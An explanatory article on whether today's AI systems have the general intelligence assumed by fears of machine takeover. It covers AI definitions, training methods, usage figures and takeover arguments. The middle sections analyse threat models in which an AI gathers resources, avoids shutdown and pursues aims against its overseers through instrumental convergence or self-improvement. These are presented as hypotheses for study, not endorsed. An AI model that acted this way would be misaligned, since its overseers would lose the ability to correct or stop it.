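# Whether today's AI systems have the general intelligence that fears of machine takeover assume

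## What "AI" refers to today

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science in which researchers build programs for tasks that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. In everyday speech, "AI" also refers to the programs themselves. Some researchers and heads of AI companies fear a machine takeover, in which a future program takes control of society away from humans. Such a program would have broad abilities, act on its own and plan ahead. The word "AI" covers a much wider range of programs, from email filters to programs that work on software for hours unsupervised, so a claim about one AI product may not apply to another.

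### The name and its official definitions

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. They proposed a two-month summer study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. Their seven topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, the formation of abstractions, self-improvement, and the role of chance in creative thought. They blamed slow progress less on weak computers than on programmers' inability to make full use of them.

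The proposal set a general aim but didn't prescribe a method. It included both artificial neurons and rules for reasoning with words, and researchers have called both approaches AI ever since. Narrow products came later, as researchers solved single pieces of the problem and called the results AI too. People who want to stress the original ambition now use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

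Governments needed a definition of AI that officials could apply. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts a machine-based system as AI if it infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. A separate sentence adds that systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt once in use. Member countries approved this wording in November 2023 to revise a 2019 definition, and the OECD (2024) clarified the revised version in a memorandum.

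Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI products, repeats most of the OECD's wording. The main difference is that the Act makes autonomy part of the definition, while the OECD mentions it as something that varies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements: a machine basis, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on the surroundings.

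The Commission reads the definition as requiring autonomy, but a system meets this requirement if a person types something in and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Adaptiveness, meaning that the system keeps learning in use, is optional. An objective can be a formula that the developers set the program to minimise. A product can therefore be autonomous and have objectives in the legal sense while lacking the independence and long-range aims that matter for a takeover.

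Inference is the main criterion the European Commission uses to exclude software from its definition of AI. The Commission leaves out programs that only carry out fixed instructions, such as a database query, and very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. It includes systems that learn from data, as well as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists supplied.

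The boundary of the definition is unclear in places. The Commission lists search methods among AI techniques, yet it excludes a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, although such programs were among the showpieces of early AI research. It names an email spam detector as an AI system, but its discussion of optimisation places logistic regression, a common way to build a spam detector, among the traditional methods outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. For most products the answer makes little difference, because the Act places no duties on the vast majority of systems that meet the definition.

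### A spam filter and an agent

A simple spam filter shows how little a system needs to count as AI. Its makers collect emails that people have labelled as spam or wanted, and count how often each word occurs in each group. Suppose, with invented figures, that "prize" is 20 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, "refund" 8 times as common, and "meeting" one tenth as common. If half of all mail is spam, the starting odds are 1 to 1. For a new message that contains all three words, the odds that it is spam are 20 × 8 × 0.1 = 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17 or about 94%, so the filter moves it to the junk folder.

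Statisticians call this method naive Bayes, "naive" because it multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently. The finished system is a table of word counts, some multiplication and a threshold. It can represent only word frequencies, and it runs only when a message arrives.

A programmer can ask a coding agent, in a single request, to find out why an online shop's checkout page rejects valid cards and to fix the problem. The agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that its developers trained first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer, reason or act. The model writes a command to search the shop's code, and the software around it runs the command and returns the result as text. The model then writes a change to a file and a command to run the tests, receives an error message and writes a different change. This loop can run for hundreds of steps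 before the programmer looks at it again.

Testers judge such agents' work as they would judge a colleague's. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses a set of coding tasks called FrontierCode 2.0, which test whether the person responsible for the code would accept the agent's change. No one could apply that test to a spam filter, yet the filter and the agent both satisfy Article 3(1) and count as "autonomous" under it.

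Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that using the single word "AI" for different technologies confuses debate, as it would confuse debate about transport if people had only the word "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to spacecraft. They distinguish predictive AI from generative AI. Institutions use predictive AI to forecast what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and base decisions on the forecast. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or other content. They argue that predictive AI often fails because people's futures are hard to foresee by any method, and that generative AI has made real progress, though it is unreliable.

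Their distinction is based more on how systems are used than on how they work. A language model also makes predictions, but it predicts text rather than someone's future. Agents are harder to classify because some of the text they generate is commands that change files, send messages or spend money. We therefore can't infer much about what an agent can do from evidence that courts or employers bought bad forecasting software, and an agent's success at programming is no reason to trust the forecasting software.

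### The main families of systems

Prediction and ranking systems are the least visible family of AI systems. Banks use them to flag suspicious payments, utilities to estimate demand for electricity, and online platforms to choose the next video or advertisement. Each produces a score or an ordering for one narrow purpose. Perception systems turn images and sound into labels or words. They recognise speech, find cars in camera images, or mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Many equal or beat people at their one task but can do nothing else.

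Generative models produce new material. The best known write text, but others now make videos and simulated worlds. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes 15-second videos that a user can revise by conversation, and Genie 4, which generates a continuous world at 24 frames per second while the user steers through it and changes the weather with typed instructions.

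Agents are generative models run in a loop with tools so that they can take many actions towards a goal. Developers sell them for coding, office work and "computer use", in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents computer use as a main feature of the new models. Google offers a preview in which one instruction starts a team of agents.

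Some AI systems control robots, which have sensors and motors and can make physical mistakes such as dropping objects. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. That is a good result, but sorting parts is a narrow job, and engineers have arranged the factory for machines.

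The families overlap. A self-driving car combines perception, prediction and steering decisions, and the same language model can answer questions in a chat window, repair software as an agent and plan a robot's movements. Using one model for such different tasks is fairly new, and it is why the debate about general intelligence focuses on language models and the agents developers build from them.

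### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems above come from machine learning, which means making a program by adjusting numbers, called parameters, to fit data instead of writing its rules by hand. The naive Bayes filter has a few parameters for each word in its table, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, in which the parameters determine how much each number counts and how information from one token affects another. The result is a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and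 repeats the procedure to produce the next token.

Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives an enormous body of text and must predict each token from those before it. If it gives the true next token the probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*. For example, if the text "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the penalty, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process on more text. Researchers track progress with the average penalty on text that the model has not seen, called log-perplexity, where lower is better.

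Nobody has to label the text at this stage, because it already contains the right answers. The European Commission therefore lists next-token prediction under self-supervised learning and the spam detector under supervised learning.

A pretrained model continues text, so it is not necessarily a good assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller collection of examples, such as conversations with helpful, correct replies. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and differs only in the data.

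Reinforcement learning is training by reward, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. In a common form of the method, the training program raises the probability of each passing attempt in proportion to how far it scored above the average (0.75), and lowers the probability of each failing attempt in proportion to how far it scored below (0.25). The score doesn't identify which step made the difference, but over many problems, the behaviours that lead to passes become more frequent.

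Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. For qualities like tact or clarity, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning matters to the argument about takeover because it selects for results. A pretrained model imitates text, but heavy reinforcement learning also gives it habits that earned reward, whether or not any person ever wrote that way.

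### How a model runs

Current models usually write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. This helps partly because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer text gives it more computation in total, and each new step can draw on results already written down. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cannot switch this reasoning off. Google offers four levels of reasoning for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A test score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, since the same model can do worse when it is allowed less reasoning.

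A model can only produce tokens. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The harness also sets limits, such as which files an agent may open and when it must ask a person for permission. Two companies can build very different products from the same model by using different harnesses.

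A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. TecAdmin gives one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 750,000 English words by the rule of thumb above. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with knowledge up to June, so it can learn of later events only from text that a user or a tool supplies. A harness can give an agent a kind of memory, without changing the network, by saving notes to a file and putting them back into the context the next day.

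According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic supplies it only to organisations it has vetted.

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-November 2026 with 65 points, according to PYMNTS. The index is a combined score for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

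### Who uses AI, and for what

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and roughly one in five now says yes. These firms can be using anything from a chatbot that drafts letters to a camera system that inspects parts, so the figure is a better measure of how widely the label "AI" is used than of how widely any one technology is.

Chatbots have spread faster among individuals. OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2025. In August 2026 the company reported more than a billion, according to *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article does not specify whether that is a weekly count, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

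*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of what these people do. The study covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute, and used language models to sort the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, practical guidance made up about 29%, and tutoring, which is part of that category, made up about 10% of all messages. Programming was a small share.

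OpenAI has since turned this kind of analysis into a monthly series called Signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, writing 21.4% and information seeking 20.2%. Of all messages, 32.2% concerned work. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts help with coding at 4.6%.

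The trends are less certain than such precise figures make them look. Between July 2024 and mid-2025, the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, but only from 16.7% to 18.3% in Signals. OpenAI gave the classifying models the same instructions in both cases, but the sampling differed. The researchers took one message from each conversation, while Signals draws a million messages a month. Both series show that writing's share has fallen and that most people use ChatGPT for advice, facts and drafts.

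Work use has also become more varied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. One product therefore serves a wide range of jobs, which no spam filter or chess program ever did.

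Signals covers adults on consumer plans. It excludes OpenAI's Enterprise customers and its coding agent, Codex, so the figures include hardly any of the long, unattended jobs in which AI comes closest to the machine that takeover arguments describe.

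## What takeover arguments assume about the machine

Fear of a machine takeover predates any system that could attempt one. The best-known versions of the takeover argument date from 1965 to 2025, and the machines they describe differ considerably in ability.

### The machines in the main texts

The British statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought human survival depended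 on building one early.

Good's argument has a gap, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then approaches 20 points but never reaches it, however many redesigns follow. An intelligence explosion requires gains that shrink more slowly than this, if at all, and redesigns that follow each other quickly.

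The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest, but he didn't assume that a dangerous machine would start out equally good at everything. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help a machine take control of the world:

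- improving its own intelligence
- strategy, meaning the pursuit of distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- earning money

A machine with one of these skills can use it to gain others. One that is very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills. Bostrom measures the superpowers against the abilities of other agents, so hacking skill that would overwhelm today's defences might not count as a superpower if the defenders had equally good AI.

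*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence. Two of them are the ability to do most cognitive tasks that humans can do and a single measurable quantity. If intelligence is a single quantity, progress in programming is evidence of progress in persuasion, but if it is a collection of abilities, researchers have to test each one separately.

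In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) set a less demanding and more precise standard with three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

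Carlsmith illustrates the conditions with existing systems. MuZero, a program that learns board and video games, is an agentic planner, while a thermostat is not. AlphaGo, which plays Go, lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use this knowledge in its plans, so a language model that merely writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify.

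Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if developers build superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default. They are concerned about machines that outdo people at scientific discovery, social manipulation and strategic planning as clearly as chess programs outdo them at chess. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they call chatbots "a pit stop" on AI companies' way to superintelligence. They add that heavy spending by these companies doesn't prove that smarter-than-human AI is close.

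These arguments are therefore all about future machines. Carlsmith judged that the systems of 2021 didn't meet his conditions because they lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, argues that the release of ChatGPT led many people who had asked what would happen if superintelligence existed to treat its arrival as inevitable. The original arguments don't establish that superintelligence will arrive, because they are mostly about what such a machine would do once it existed.

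### Seven premises about the machine

Taken together, the takeover arguments rely on seven premises:

1. Breadth. The machine can handle many kinds of task, including kinds that its developers did not prepare it for.
2. Planning over long periods. It can pursue a goal through many steps, for weeks or longer, and change its plan after a setback.
3. Awareness of its own situation. It can tell that it is an AI system, whether it is in training or in use, and what people could do to it.
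4. Learning from experience while in use. It gains lasting knowledge and skills after its release.
5. Expert or better skill in hacking, persuasion and research. It matches or beats specialists at the tasks that bring power.
6. Improving AI itself. It can design better AI systems without depending on human researchers.
7. Pursuing aims against its overseers' wishes. It acts on goals that its developers and users did not intend, and persists when they try to stop it.

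No single argument needs all seven. The intelligence explosion argument depends on the machine's ability to improve AI, but Carlsmith's does not. He also leaves out learning while in use and doesn't require a system to match people at everything. His definition of planning is broad enough to include choosing a single move in a game. The list includes long plans and continued learning because a takeover would probably take time and its opponents would change their tactics, so a machine could not rely entirely on what it learned in training.

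*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares its own claims with Carlsmith's in a table, which matches situational awareness, the third premise above, with his strategic awareness. But a system can have either without the other. It might recognise that it is in a test but have no idea how to gain power, or it might describe in detail how a government could fall without connecting this with its own position.

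The last premise is the only one that describes a tendency rather than an ability. Carlsmith expects this tendency because power is useful for almost any objective. Suppose a company instructs an agent to maximise the company's profits. The agent could earn more with more money and computing power, and it would earn nothing after being switched off. If it plans well and understands these facts, it has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave it either goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

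Carlsmith separates power-seeking from ordinary malfunction. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. An AI system that doesn't seek power can also do great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist correction.

Even a machine with all the relevant abilities would not make a takeover certain. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 65% that building systems that met his three conditions would be possible and financially feasible by 2070. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe by that date at about 5%. The other steps in his argument therefore had a combined probability of about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). These steps include strong incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of giving them safe objectives, and people's failure to correct the problem in time. In May 2022 he raised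 the overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the figures subjective and unstable, but they show that most of his doubt was about what would happen after the technology became possible.

### Why behaviour is enough

Most of these premises concern what a machine does, and a machine could meet them without humanlike understanding or consciousness. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives, whatever algorithm it runs. A system that finds a way around every obstacle to its goal is just as hard to stop whether or not it experiences wanting that goal.

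Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page of their supplement. They compare AI with submarines, which move through water without swimming as people do. They think consciousness may be part of how humans predict and steer the world, but that a machine could do so by other means.

Understanding still matters as evidence about future behaviour. A system that has memorised the answers to familiar problems may fail on an unfamiliar one, and an attempt to take power would involve many unfamiliar problems. People dispute whether a text predictor can understand anything, but this matters to the takeover arguments only insofar as it affects how well a system copes with new situations.

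### Capability and power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become far more capable but reject the takeover argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides "intelligence" into capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's environment. For example, a program that can find a flaw in a bank's software has power over the bank's money only if it can also reach the bank's network, get past the other safeguards and avoid notice until it has transferred the money.

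*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, describes the essay's diagram of two routes from capability to loss of control. On the superintelligence view, more capable systems almost inevitably become more powerful, so safety depends on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a capable system gets. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

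In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, through a long causal chain that gives them many chances to intervene after a developer has trained a model. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this chain into four stages, each with its own speed limit: new capabilities, products, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by the wider society. For instance, almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

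The barrier in that example fell quickly. Use of thinking models rose sharply after GPT-5 came with a switcher that chose the model automatically. Other barriers are harder to remove with a product update. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of delay are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that AI will far surpass people at the skills that bring power. They count the use of tools as part of human ability, so they think AI systems should be compared with trained people who have AI of their own. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting,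 so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limit comes from the problem itself. If the available data leave an election uncertain, more computing power can't remove the uncertainty.

This point is stronger for elections than for hacking, where a program can test thousands of attacks and see at once which work. An attacker may also need to breach only one of the systems that defenders have to protect.

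Narayanan and Kapoor give self-improvement less weight than their opponents do. They argue that a system can't remove external limits, such as laws or slow organisations, by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and without a scientific breakthrough. In a footnote, however, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds a better successor. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires their essay but presents this possibility as the main case against it.

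*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accuses proponents of the normal-technology view of inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. The guide rejects that reading, since it recommends treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and expects its effects to be profound. But the reply is right that slow early adoption is weak evidence about how much control people will have later. External limits work only while people maintain them, and dkalish expects the profit motive and competition between the United States and China to weaken them. A company that lets an agent send payments or change the company's software without approval has itself turned the agent's capability into power.

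### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society through many such decisions, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by machines to seize power. They first observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee, for example, because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to supply it and customers earn money from their own work.

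If AI systems did most of this work better or more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would make up a shrinking share of income, and consumers would have less influence over what the economy produced. A state that raised most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to win political and cultural support for replacing more people, which would make them richer still.

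Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. None of the systems has to be aware of its own situation, improve AI or defy its overseers. A system could do exactly what its owner asked and still contribute to the outcome. However, the argument makes the strong assumption that AI systems would together replace people across almost all cognitive work, although no single system would have to do everything.

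The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and he expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause conflict before the technology arrives. Beliefs about AI can change events whether or not they are accurate, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail.

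Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors would displace those who resisted automation, and that companies would use their economic power to weaken political opposition. This is plausible for a single firm that refuses to automate, but less convincing for a mass movement that wins an election and restricts automation by law. Such a movement could protect people's influence in one country, but its government would still face economic and military pressure from countries that had automated further.

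## How the systems are built: old techniques and more computing

Some sceptics doubt that today's systems could have the general intelligence that takeover fears assume. They argue that modern AI is mostly twentieth-century statistics run on much larger computers, and that making an old technique bigger doesn't turn it into a general intelligence. Their history is largely right, but whether their conclusion follows depends on what the extra computing changed.

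### Where the parts come from

Text prediction, the core of pretraining, is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitation English from the frequencies of letters and words. In 1951 he estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a passage.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed neurons with thresholds in 1943. Rosenblatt added a rule for learning the weights from examples, by shifting them towards the right answer after each mistake.

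A single perceptron has limits that no amount of computing removes, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969). Suppose a perceptron with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* should output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* can't be negative. Either input alone must produce a 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A network with an extra layer of neurons can solve the problem, but Rosenblatt's rule couldn't train one.

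Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to the error in the output. It starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus. Developers still use it to calculate the small changes to parameters that make up pretraining. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general procedure in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams applied it to neural networks in 1986. They showed that the middle layers learned useful features that nobody had specified.

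Williams published the basic rule of policy-gradient learning in 1992. It makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than usual:

change in parameters = *η* × (*R* − *b*) × ∇ ln *p*(action)

Here *R* is the reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, and *η* sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a programming problem, *R* − *b* was 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. Trial-and-error learning was already familiar, but Williams proved that his updates increase the expected reward on average.

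In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a design for networks that read a sequence one item at a time. In earlier networks of this kind, the training signal usually shrank at every step back through the sequence. A signal that keeps 90% of its strength at each step has less than 0.003% left after 100 steps. An LSTM has memory cells that preserve the signal, and gates that learn when to store and release information. The idea was new, but most of today's language models no longer use it.

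Attention lets a network weigh all the words in a text by their relevance to the word it is working on. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation network in 2014. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the step-by-step reading used in earlier networks and built the transformer from attention and ordinary layers. Most of its parts already existed. Its great advantage was that a computer could process every position in a training text at the same time, which suited graphics chips with thousands of small processors.

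Also in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better. A second network learned to predict the judgements and supplied the reward. Statisticians had been turning pairwise comparisons into scores since at least the 1950s, so the new part was using them to train a neural network on a task that nobody could write a scoring formula for.

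The most recent component is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which OpenAI brought to wide attention with its model o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. The company rewarded an experimental model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers in the required format, and the model's average accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

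The update rule comes from Williams's 1992 work, but there were few correct answers for it to reinforce until pretraining produced capable models. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the parameters don't change, so a model has to solve some problems by itself before rewards can make it better at them.

### What more computing buys

Much of the progress after 2017 came from using the same design on a larger scale. The bigger version of the original transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³, over 13,000 times as many. Its architecture was nearly the same as its predecessor GPT-2's.

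Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that progress in AI has usually come from general methods that can use more computing. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods eventually did much better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing. His lesson supports the claim that old techniques explain much of modern AI, but his purpose was to explain why those techniques succeed.

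Scaling laws make the benefit of size measurable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*L* is the log-perplexity on unseen text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. *E* is the part of the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.

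DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computing, but the formula gives 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most tests of ability. The researchers had improved the result by using a smaller model and more data.

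The formula also implies that progress by size alone takes rapidly increasing amounts of computing. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much data, or over 90 times as much computing. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, and its own constants lower the computing factor to about 50. With either set of constants, each further halving multiplies the computing by the same factor again.

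### Computing or better algorithms

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to try to separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods. Better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given log-perplexity about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, they attributed 60% to 95% of the overall improvement to growth in computing.

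*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where the efficiency gains came from. The estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that by 2023 better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together these accounted for a factor of less than 10. They estimated from other research that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

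Most of the missing gain came from the change from LSTMs to transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

This makes it hard to separate the contributions of computing and algorithms. A transformer is only modestly better than an LSTM when trained with little computing, but an LSTM would waste much of the computing in a large training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his invented figures, the design saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but is four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger.

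The distinction matters for the premise that AI could improve itself, because a system that designed better algorithms couldn't immediately build more data centres and would lose any gain that depended on larger training runs. Davidson thinks this would slow an intelligence explosion only slightly. In another invented example, a company uses three times as much computing as the year before, and its new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. With the previous year's computing, they would still be 2.5 times as efficient. The correction is small because the comparison covers only one year's growth in computing, but Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way.

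Better methods can also add up without extra hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the time on standardised hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. That is an average gain of about 4% per step. Some of these improvements may work only on those chips or on such a small model, so they don't necessarily carry over to the largest training runs.

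### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

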